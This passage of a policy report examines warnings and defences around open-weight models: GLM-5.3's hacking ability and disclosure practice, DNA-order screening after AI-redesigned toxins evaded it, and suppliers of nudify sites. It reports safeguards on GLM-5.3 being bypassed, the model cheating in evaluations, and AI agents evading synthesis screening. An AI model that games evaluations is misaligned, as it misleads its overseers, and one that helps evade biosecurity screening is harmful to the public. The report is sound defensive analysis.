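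Anthropic's researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They also made a version that refused only 6% of harmful requests. Defenders should therefore assume that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities.

Tom's Hardware was sceptical of Anthropic's warning. It pointed to the company's commercial interests, including a possible stock-market listing, and to the new models Anthropic had released soon after calling for a slower pace. It also noted that GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights and takes enormous computing power to run. However, misusers could rent access or use the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. In one Anthropic test, the Flash model turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

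*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular, which tested GLM-5.3 separately, also saw it succeed at multistage attacks but found that it violated its instructions in other evaluations. In its own tests, Z.AI had tried to prevent cheating, which can inflate scores, by removing the code's version history and restricting internet access.

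### Disclosing a flaw and disclosing a capability

Security researchers already use a procedure called coordinated disclosure to warn people about a danger without helping attackers. Someone who finds a flaw in a browser first reports it privately to the company that makes the browser. Both sides then keep the details private for a period called an embargo, which researchers often limit to about 90 days so that the company can't ignore the problem indefinitely. The company confirms the flaw, writes a patch and distributes it. Finally, one or both sides describe the flaw publicly, so that users know why they should install the patch and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

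AI companies use this procedure for flaws their models find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks of work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. The embargoed entries in Z.AI's ledger are at an earlier stage of the same process.

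Coordinated disclosure works because one organisation can fix the flaw for everyone who installs its patch. No single organisation can remove the danger from GLM-5.3, because Z.AI cannot patch the copies people have downloaded and attackers can use the model to look for many different flaws, including ones nobody has found yet. Thousands of separate teams have to fix the programs that attackers might target, and everyone who uses those programs has to install the fixes.

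An embargo on disclosing the capability would also have no clear end, because no single patch would make disclosure safe. Z.AI also could not keep the capability secret for long after release, since anyone with enough computing power can test the weights.

A developer can still run the model on widely used software, check the flaws it finds, and report each one to the software's maintainers. These reports are more useful to maintainers than a statement that the model is good at hacking, because they identify specific flaws to fix. However, the developer will miss some flaws that attackers could find, especially in private software it has no right to inspect.

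### What a warning should contain

A warning should tell people what to do differently. After intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens (digital keys to their accounts) and review recent account activity, and gave an address for reporting problems. By contrast, a hospital's security team could do little in response to Z.AI's statement that cyber capability had grown faster than expected.

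A good warning about an open-weight model would include:

- the exact versions affected, their file hashes and any known harmful derivatives;
- what the model achieved in tests, and how much time, money and human help it needed;
- how easily people can remove or bypass its safeguards;
- which kinds of software are most exposed;
- any evidence of real attacks, kept separate from test results;
- the most urgent protective steps and a contact for questions.

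The public version should leave out prompts, working exploits and details of unpatched flaws. Different recipients also need different information:

| Recipient | What the developer should send | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| People who maintain vulnerable software | Private details of each flaw, ideally with a proposed patch | Fix the flaw and distribute the patch |
| National cybersecurity agencies | Full test results, in confidence | Check the claims and alert essential services |
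| Hospitals, banks, utilities and other operators | A short list of urgent steps | Install patches, restrict access, test backups and watch for intruders |
| Model hubs and hosting companies | Hashes of harmful derivatives and signs of abuse | Remove files, close accounts and run guard models |
| Other AI developers | Test methods and early findings | Test their own models before releasing them |

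Government agencies are particularly useful when the developer has no relationship with the likely victims. A small bank may ignore a message from a foreign AI company but act on one from its own government. Some developers may also have a legal duty to notify a regulator. A warning about biological misuse would have to go to different defenders, such as DNA suppliers.

Warning a hub usually has a limited effect. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed, and many were still available in November. Some of these models have lawful uses, so a warning should name specific harmful files.

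### How much time defenders get

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in July 2026 to estimate how long defenders have before a closed model's cyber abilities reach the public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

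AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a particular flaw, and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. One of the networks required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and there GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so their lag could be slightly shorter than it measured.

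AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. GLM-5.3 soon nearly matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome test. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months later and planned to publish the weights about two weeks after that, so the delay on that test fell within AISI's range.

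But defenders only get those months if they start preparing when the closed model appears. Those who waited for Z.AI's announcement had about two weeks before the weights were due. If someone discovers a dangerous ability or serious misuse after the weights are released, attackers may already have the model, and defenders have no guaranteed head start.

Whether any of these periods is long enough depends on how quickly people patch. That varies widely, so there is no single patching time to compare with AISI's four to seven months. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days of a patch, while a hospital may need months to update a medical device because it has to wait for the manufacturer and then test the change.

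Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to make the comparison for different patching times. In his model, early access for defenders creates a head start only if they deploy protection before the weights become public and before attackers get a similar ability elsewhere. If both events happen at a constant average rate, then:

chance of protection in time = d / (d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s) × w))

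Here d is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and w is the length of the window. Rates are per year, so an average deployment time of 90 days gives a d of about 4.1. Commey's baseline value for s is 0.95, meaning that sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute. The table uses that value with illustrative deployment times:

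| Average time to deploy protection | Two-week window | Four-month window | Seven-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 37% | 92% | 93% |
| 90 days | 14% | 66% | 77% |
| 180 days | 7% | 43% | 56% |

An organisation that takes 90 days on average to patch has about a one in seven chance of being ready after two weeks and a two in three chance after four months. Faster patching can help more than a longer warning. With a four-month window, cutting the average to 30 days raises the chance from 66% to 92%, while adding three months at the 90-day average raises it only to 77%. These figures are rough because Commey assumed the rate for attackers and the model leaves out faulty patches, uneven deployment and leaks from early users.

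### October's wave of disclosures

Defenders also have to deal with many flaws at once. In late October 2026, people began using the term "Black October" for a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and others affecting GitLab, a software development platform. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyberattack responders were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and resources were going into fixing software, but he expected the number of vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

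The wave of disclosures is not good evidence of harm from GLM-5.3 specifically, because defenders were also using AI to look for flaws. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A disclosure can mean that a defender found the flaw first and that a patch is available.

Still, publishing a flaw endangers anyone who has not installed the patch, because attackers can study the same information. Anthropic's $20.40 test suggests how quickly they might use it. If an attacker can build an exploit in a day and a company takes a month to patch, the company is vulnerable for most of that month.

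More reports do not help maintainers who already have too much to do. Z.AI's ledger lists an average of about nine vulnerabilities per project, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects. If a project can fix five flaws a month but receives nine reports, its backlog grows by four a month however early the reports arrive. An AI developer can help by checking reports before sending them, ranking them by danger and supplying patches that maintainers only have to review. It could also pay for some of the work.

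An attacker can't get around a good patch just by switching from GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3, so switching models undermines patching less than it would undermine withdrawing GLM-5.3. But the attacker can move to an organisation that hasn't patched. As an invented example, suppose a warning reaches the operators of 40% of likely targets, half of them patch in time, and 70% of the blocked attackers break in somewhere else. The warning then averts 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 6%, of the harm. If only 30% found another victim, it would avert 14%. It is therefore worth helping slow organisations patch even when the best-defended ones are already safe, because blocked attackers then have fewer other targets.

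### Whether warnings help attackers

Public warnings can advertise a model to criminals, but this was a minor concern for GLM-5.3 because Z.AI had already promoted its scores on hacking tests. Anthropic did publish some information that a casual misuser might not have known, such as how cheaply the smaller model could produce an exploit, though skilled attackers could have learned this by trying the model. As with withdrawing a model, publicity is riskier for a little-known derivative. In that case, it is better to warn agencies and software makers privately, at least until the most important patches are ready.

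Another objection is that warnings exaggerate. Before Black October, Lambert had argued that little seemed to have changed more than a month after Z.AI published the weights. He thought that even a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have led to more attacks of familiar kinds, not a disaster. By the end of October he still largely held this view, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the disruption ahead. He pointed out that the research organisation Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to find an exploitable flaw in Firefox. Finding the flaw was only one of several steps an attacker would need to complete before doing harm.

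Lambert is right that a successful test is different from a successful attack. But a month without reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because companies may discover break-ins late or keep them private. Earlier warnings may also have prevented some attacks by prompting companies to patch. A developer can protect its credibility by reporting exactly what it tested and not predicting a catastrophe. An exaggerated warning could lead people to ignore a later one that matters.

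### Open models as a defence

Defenders can also use the model they are being warned about. Hugging Face did something similar in July with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, when closed models' safeguards obstructed its investigation of an attack that involved "tens of thousands of automated actions" (Fortune, 2026). According to The Stack, its security team ran the model on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries the attackers had left behind. This also meant that the company did not have to send these records to an AI provider.

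This is good evidence that open weights can help in an emergency, but one case is not enough to conclude that releasing GLM-5.3 did more good than harm. A closed model with fewer restrictions might have worked just as well if Hugging Face had arranged access beforehand. Many small organisations would not have arranged this, and some would not have qualified for access.

Commey argues that state agencies and large criminal groups may be able to steal a restricted model or get a similar one elsewhere, while ordinary defenders wait. His baseline assumes that defenders take about 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, longer than sophisticated attackers. If that is right, withholding weights leaves those attackers with an advantage. But less capable attackers have few alternatives, so they gain the most from a public release. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly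 unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

His argument supports a warning that includes practical help for defenders, such as free scanning or instructions for using the model on their own code. Z.AI's offer to scan open-source projects is an example. Such scanning would be most valuable before the weights become public, when attackers have less access to the model.

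### Letting defenders go first

In July 2026, two weeks before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the American company Thinking Machines proposed giving defenders earlier access to powerful models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* compared this to the time software makers get to patch a flaw before it is made public. Defenders would first use the model through a service the developer controls, to find and patch weaknesses in their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before the developer decided whether to publish the weights.

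The developer would move to the next stage only if the evidence supported it, and might never publish the weights. Unless it published them, it would keep the same controls as the operator of a closed model. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need access to prepare, but that every expansion of access also increases the number of people who could misuse the model.

The company has not yet had to apply the full plan to a model as dangerous as GLM-5.3. It had recently published the weights of two less capable models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after running its own tests, giving four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuning versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. None of this revealed a material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, so the company had little reason to withhold the weights.

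Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed a similar sequence, but the plan depends on people patching their systems, and two weeks is very little time for that. Thinking Machines did not say how long each stage should last, what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

A longer wait would have given defenders more time, but another well-funded team could have tried to build a similar model in the meantime, because GLM-5.2's weights were already public. Z.AI had started from the same base as GLM-5.2 and made all of GLM-5.3's improvements through further training.

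## Screening DNA orders: the Paraphrase Project

An AI model can propose a design for a toxin or a virus, but making it usually requires DNA that encodes it, and most laboratories order that DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order whichever model the customer used, so switching to another open-weight model does not help a misuser at this step.

In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers found that openly available AI tools could redesign a known poison so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed it. They privately warned the people who could fix the software, helped them fix it, and published the details later.

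### How a supplier screens an order

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the order of the amino acids largely determines a protein's shape and function. DNA holds the instructions for building the chain. A biologist who wants to study a protein can send the DNA sequence that encodes it to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it within days, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains.

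Before accepting the order, a careful supplier checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether their stated purpose is plausible (*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, 2026). Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. It compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

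If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order. An employee then decides whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. American guidance has advised suppliers to check with the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the police.

Even compiling the database is difficult, because governments regulate dangerous organisms and toxins without listing all their sequences. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group with more than 40 members in 10 countries, has tried to compile a shared list. In 2025 it set up a separate body to continue this work with outside experts.

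The software is good at recognising known threats in their natural form. The US standards agency NIST sent a test set to the makers of several screening tools without telling them which sequences were dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025). Some disagreements arose because the makers defined "sequence of concern" differently.

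Real attempts at misuse seem to be rare. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience and chairs the IGSC, said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thought the number of people really attempting misuse might be "very close to zero". If so, nearly every flagged order comes from a lawful customer, and refusing them all would mostly obstruct research. But the count of referrals can't include orders that the software missed.

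### What the Microsoft team found

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete example for a workshop he was preparing on AI and biosecurity. He and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer on his team, used openly available protein-design tools, including one from Microsoft researchers, to generate thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin. The new amino-acid sequences looked unfamiliar, but the proteins might still have folded into much the same shape. Horvitz compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which gave the project its name.

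Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the altered sequences through their screening software, which failed to flag them. The industry's screening tools checked for resemblance to known sequences, and the design tools had removed much of it.

The researchers then checked whether the weakness was limited to ricin. Diggans said in a Microsoft podcast that they expanded the list to 62 toxins under export controls or of similar concern, plus 10 viral proteins. The team generated about 76,000 designs from these 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and tested four screening tools on them.

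Most random changes to a protein would ruin it, so a design that screening misses matters only if the protein might work. The researchers used software to predict each design's shape, then scored how closely it matched the original protein's shape and how reliable the prediction was likely to be. It was most important for the screening tools to catch designs that scored well on both.

The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but differed widely on the redesigned ones. One missed more than three-quarters of the potential toxins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that after the makers patched their software, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that were more likely to work. The remaining 3% is an average across tools, and a supplier's protection depends on which tool it uses.

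DNA suppliers had faced a similar problem before, when biologists began routinely rewriting DNA so that a different organism could produce the same protein more efficiently. Comparing DNA alone became unreliable, so all suppliers had to start comparing proteins as well. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, took part in the Paraphrase Project and sees the new patches as another such step. She expects them to become less effective as design tools produce proteins that look less like anything in nature.

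The patches also had to work on shorter pieces of DNA, because a customer might order a gene in parts. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 700,000 fragments from 5,505 sequences. Two of the four patched tools reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but updated versions of both did better.

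This result is encouraging, but it slightly overstates how well the tools perform. The researchers used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four tools had already detected when whole. The test therefore measured whether cutting up a recognisable design hides it, and left out most of the designs that had been hardest to detect. Even on these easier designs, the tools' scores varied considerably at 50 nucleotides, from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every label was right.

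### What computer tests cannot show

The Microsoft team did not make any of the proteins. A predicted shape is only indirect evidence of what a protein does, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that laboratory work would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit it.

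In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues avoided this problem by redesigning harmless proteins and testing them in the laboratory. They found that a design could have the right predicted shape and still lose its activity. They concluded that the tools of the time could not reliably redesign a protein to evade screening and still work. They also found that testing the designs took a lot of time, skill and money, which anyone misusing the tools would need too.

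Several of these researchers, including Horvitz and Diggans, had worked on the Paraphrase Project. They had little incentive to play down their own discovery, so the reassuring result is fairly credible. But harmless proteins may not behave like toxins, and the behavior of a single protein does not reliably predict that of a whole organism. A redesigned viral protein might work in a test tube even if the virus carrying it cannot infect a cell or spread between people.

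The finding may also go out of date as AI improves. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a benchmark on which AI agents outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments and evading synthesis screening. A laboratory robot then assembled DNA with the intended sequence by following instructions a model had written. Producing a weapon would take several more steps, but designing and assembling the DNA used to require a trained person.

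### Fixing the software before publishing

Horvitz and Wittmann wrote up their first results in October 2023 and showed them to a few trusted people, including some in the US government. A biosecurity official at the White House science office called the weakness the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and organised the response the way they would handle a serious software flaw, bringing in screening-software makers, suppliers and biosecurity experts.

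Wittmann recalls that the first patches reached all the major screening platforms within a week or two. The team then spent months checking whether the patches worked on proteins other than ricin. Around July 2024, after ten months of confidential work, it told the IGSC's members about the weakness and how to get the updated software. A preprint with few sensitive details followed in December 2024. The full paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

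Coordinated disclosure suited this weakness much better than it suited GLM-5.3's hacking ability, because a few software makers could fix the screening tools that many suppliers used. But anyone with the same public design tools could have repeated the experiment, so secrecy was useful only until the patches were distributed.

The researchers spent far longer deciding what to publish than fixing the software. Some of the experts they consulted wanted full disclosure so that others could build better defences, and some thought nobody should ever share such information. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would make misuse less work than starting from the public tools. This let them publish more than they had in the preprint. Alexanian says people who develop biological design tools found the paper convincing because it contained real data.

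The Paraphrase Project team withheld the redesigned sequences, the record of which sequences the software had caught, and the code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how researchers can apply to IBBIS for access. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Rejected applicants are told why and can respond. IBBIS can also release material once it is no longer dangerous, and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely.

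A developer that discovers a dangerous biological capability in its own model could follow much the same order: tell the makers of screening software, test their patches, inform suppliers, then publish. If the weights are already public, it should start on the patches without waiting for agreement on publication. The Paraphrase team handled the patches separately from publication, so nearly two years of discussion about the paper did not delay them.

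Under tiered access, outside researchers who want to check the published results must rely partly on a committee's judgement. That seems acceptable here because the committee is independent of Microsoft and explains its refusals. A developer that controlled access to evidence about its own model would be more tempted to refuse its critics.

### When suppliers ship anyway

Good screening software does not help if a supplier does not run it or ignores its results. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) recounts that in 2006 a journalist at *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. A much larger test in October 2023 suggested that suppliers still had serious problems.

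Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the test to the US Senate (Esvelt, 2024). With the FBI's approval, his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no connection to influenza research and lied about their employer. He said 36 of the suppliers shipped DNA, together enough to make the virus three times over.

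The researchers had disguised the orders only to a limited extent. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* explains that they designed the fragments so that any supplier following the US screening guidance of the time could have detected them. They then counted how many suppliers asked about the customer's legitimacy and how many shipped. The test therefore measured whether suppliers followed that guidance, and even a perfect score would not have proved that they could stop a more sophisticated attempt at misuse.

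Membership of the industry group made little difference. Twenty-four of the 25 non-members shipped the influenza fragments, as did 12 members. The researchers also ordered ricin fragments from eight of the non-members, and all eight sent them.

The IGSC called the study misleading. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) reports that the IGSC argued suppliers knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Suppliers do have less reason to worry about a well-known laboratory than about a stranger, but someone planning misuse can falsely claim a connection to such a laboratory, which is why the guidance told suppliers to contact the institution's biosafety officer. The MIT connection explains why suppliers trusted the order, but it is a weaker justification for not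 contacting that officer.

The suppliers did not break the law, because American rules on dangerous pathogens did not cover the fragments. The researchers want the government to regulate such fragments like the pathogens they come from. That would give suppliers a much stronger reason to screen orders, though it would also burden laboratories that use the fragments for vaccines and other lawful research.

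The test took place just as Microsoft was discovering the weakness in the software, so it doesn't show how well suppliers use the patched tools. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research group, planned tests for 2024 and 2025 that would vary the customer and the danger of the sequence. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes how these tests would cover the supplier's follow-up questions as well as its software. Diggans wants researchers to repeat the Paraphrase study every six months because design tools change quickly. Supplier tests probably need repeating too, since a company can change its staff or procedures without changing its software.

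### What the law requires

In the United States, screening has developed mainly through guidance and conditions on federal funding. In its 2023 guidance, the US health department asked companies throughout the supply chain to check their customers. In a 2024 framework, the White House told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. It also asked suppliers to detect dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, and recommended that they be able to detect sequences as short as 50 nucleotides by October 2026.

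That framework never became a settled requirement. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and that October Diggans said the government was still rewriting it. In June 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* still described it as a policy that "would have established" screening as a condition of research funding.

Even if the condition took effect, it would not apply to someone spending their own money. It would influence suppliers indirectly, because universities buy a lot of DNA and suppliers want to keep them as customers. A supplier with few publicly funded customers could ignore it. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a 2026 Senate bill, would instead create enforceable screening duties if Congress passed it.

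Other governments have moved towards screening. Britain has published voluntary guidance for suppliers. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) counts New Zealand among the governments that have put forward guidance or legislation, but criticises these efforts for focusing on lists of known pathogens.

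National rules can leave gaps because suppliers ship across borders. If one country required screening and its neighbour did not, someone planning misuse could order from the neighbour unless customs officers or the law stopped the import. A common standard would also help honest suppliers, who otherwise pay for checks that their competitors can skip.

### What a model developer can contribute

Besides warning suppliers that its model is dangerous, a developer can help the makers of screening software, who need examples of what the model can produce, including after someone has fine-tuned it or removed its safeguards. The developer can generate these on a computer without making any DNA, then share them through an organisation such as IBBIS. Alexanian wants to build a channel for AI developers to report such discoveries, before the research is published, to the people who must respond.

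Useful test sets also include harmless designs, because a tool that flagged everything would catch every toxin. In the 2026 fragment study, Wittmann and colleagues used 1,036 harmless sequences for this purpose. A developer of a protein-design model is well placed to supply more, because most of its users are doing lawful work and the developer knows what kinds of protein they want.

AI companies could also fund regular tests of suppliers or subsidize good screening software for small ones. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has already supported the EBRC's supplier tests, and Microsoft has paid for the IBBIS access system. Somebody other than the AI company should choose the tests and publish the results, because a developer that plans to release a powerful biological model has an interest in hearing that screening works.

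Developers also buy DNA, either directly or through laboratories that test their models' designs. They can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't screen orders, and contractually require partner laboratories to do the same. One AI company probably buys too little to change a supplier's behaviour. If drug companies and universities joined them, a supplier that didn't screen would lose many of its best customers, though it could still sell to buyers who wanted to avoid screening.

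Developers can also build checks into the design tool itself. *BioFirewall* reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, recommends screening what users ask for and what the tool produces, and attaching a cryptographic signature to each design's record. This works well on a hosted service, but with open weights a user can delete the checks and leave out the signature. Signatures could still be useful if suppliers asked more questions about unsigned designs, though many honest researchers would also have unsigned designs, at least at first.

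Wittmann doubts that checks inside a biological model can provide most of the protection, because the same abilities produce medicines and poisons. A person can look at a picture and decide that a model should not have made it, but nobody can reliably do this with an unfamiliar protein. He thinks safeguards should mainly apply to the wider system around the model. This view is plausible, but it also suits open-weight developers, since it supports releasing the model and leaving others to manage the danger. In a stricter version, Tse and colleagues treat mandatory checks by DNA suppliers as part of a society's ability to absorb risk, so a developer should be more cautious about releasing a model where those checks are weak.

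### Where screening does not reach

A misuser can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. IGSC members, which do screen, account for roughly 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to a commonly quoted industry estimate. The share of misusers who order from them is probably lower, because misusers have a reason to avoid screening.

Suppliers also cannot check DNA that people make themselves with benchtop synthesisers, which are laboratory machines that produce short pieces of DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these machines can bypass sequence screening, customer checks and comparison between orders. Manufacturers could check buyers and build screening into the machines, but a determined owner might disable the software or resell the machine. Using one takes skill and chemicals, so for now ordering DNA is more convenient.

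The invented figures below illustrate how much these gaps matter compared with better software. They cover only misuse that requires ordered DNA and use the same measure of harm averted as before.

| Situation | Reach | Stop rate | Replacement | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participating suppliers screen carefully | 60% | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| Their software improves further | 60% | 97% | 50% | 29% |
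| They ship nearly everything, as in Esvelt's test | 60% | 5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| A law makes nearly all suppliers screen carefully | 90% | 90% | 20% | 65% |

The patch was still worth making, because without it a misuser with the right tools might have evaded even careful suppliers. But once the software works reasonably well, getting the remaining suppliers to screen orders and making sure they all act on flags should prevent much more harm than catching the last few designs it misses.

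Some attacks don't require ordering DNA. A person can extract certain toxins from plants or steal a pathogen from a laboratory. Chemical weapons don't need DNA either. A few years before the Paraphrase Project, other researchers used an AI tool to look for molecules similar to nerve agents, and it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including the known agent VX. Anyone trying to make one would need chemicals and equipment, so the equivalent warning would have to go to the companies that sell them.

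## App stores, payment firms and courts: services that make fake nude images

Businesses that sell fake nude images of real people depend on other companies, much as someone who needs synthetic DNA usually has to buy it from a company that can refuse the order. These "nudify" services rent servers and web addresses, advertise, and collect payments. An app store, a payment firm or a court may therefore be able to stop one, even though nobody can recall the image model it runs on.

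### From an open model to a paid website

Running an open-weight image generator and adapting it to make nude pictures of a particular person takes some skill. A nudify service does this work for its customers. The operator typically starts with an open-weight model, either Stable Diffusion or Flux, and puts it behind a simple web page. A customer uploads an ordinary photograph, and the model replaces the clothes with an invented body. Services commonly give away one to five images and then charge $0.10 to $0.50 for each additional one, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

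Some users of these services are children. Fortune (2024) reported that a Spanish court had sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nude images of their classmates, and that the tool used to make the images was still online.

In December 2023, the research company Graphika described services that make fake nude images as an established industry. It counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in one month, and found that spam links to these services on sites including Reddit and X had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of the year. In March 2026, ISD identified 181 such websites, which together had averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month since December 2025.

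The market has probably grown, but these figures don't show by how much. ISD included face-swapping and image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, and some of their visitors presumably had innocent purposes. The ten most popular sites on ISD's list received 161 million visits in three months. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. The two lists probably cover different kinds of site.

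There is less information about revenue. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers, at rates of up to 40% of the resulting sales. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million.

### What the services buy from other companies

ISD examined the technical records of the 181 sites in its study. In 2025, Indicator had reviewed 85 sites by hand. Both found that the services relied heavily on a few well-known suppliers.

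| What the site needs | Supplier | Sites | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery of pages and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | 104 of 181 | ISD |
| A registered web address | Namecheap | 65 of 181 | ISD |
| Hosting or delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 of 85 | Indicator |
| Simple sign-in | Google | 53 of 85 | Indicator |
| Card payments | Square | 39 of 181 | ISD |
| Card payments | Stripe | 25 of 181 | ISD |
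| Card payments | PayPal | 20 of 181 | ISD |

The payment figures are the weakest, because ISD counted sites that mentioned a payment company without checking whether that company processed their payments. ISD also found no evidence that the payment firms knew what the sites were doing.

A supplier may serve many of the sites, but the share it stops by withdrawing service depends on how easily operators can replace it. If a site loses Google sign-in, it can ask customers to create a password. Sites that lose Cloudflare can move to a competitor, often quickly, so ISD expects that lasting disruption will require several suppliers to act together.

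Some operators also run more than one website. When ISD looked closely at 28 sites, it found at least 12 groups of sites that seemed to share an operator, based on matching icons alone. A supplier that closes one site may leave its operator with several others, so it should look for all of the operator's accounts.

### San Francisco sues the websites

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudify sites (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). He did not yet know who owned many of them (Los Angeles Times, *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). The city argued that the sites broke laws on deepfake and child pornography and California's unfair competition law, and asked the court to close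 them.

By June 2025, ten sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). Some of the companies that register web addresses had helped. One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. When Mantzarlis interviewed City Attorney Chiu in February 2026 for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), 11 of the original sites had closed, "at least in California", and a second defendant had settled. Chiu expected default judgments against three more defendants for failing to respond, and his office was still trying to serve papers on another.

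Eleven of 16 is a stop rate of 69%, but the worldwide rate is lower because a site that blocks only Californians still works elsewhere. The suit's reach is harder to estimate. The city sensibly chose very popular sites, since a few sites can attract much of the traffic. The largest site in ISD's later sample had over 9 million monthly visitors, more than a fifth of the total.

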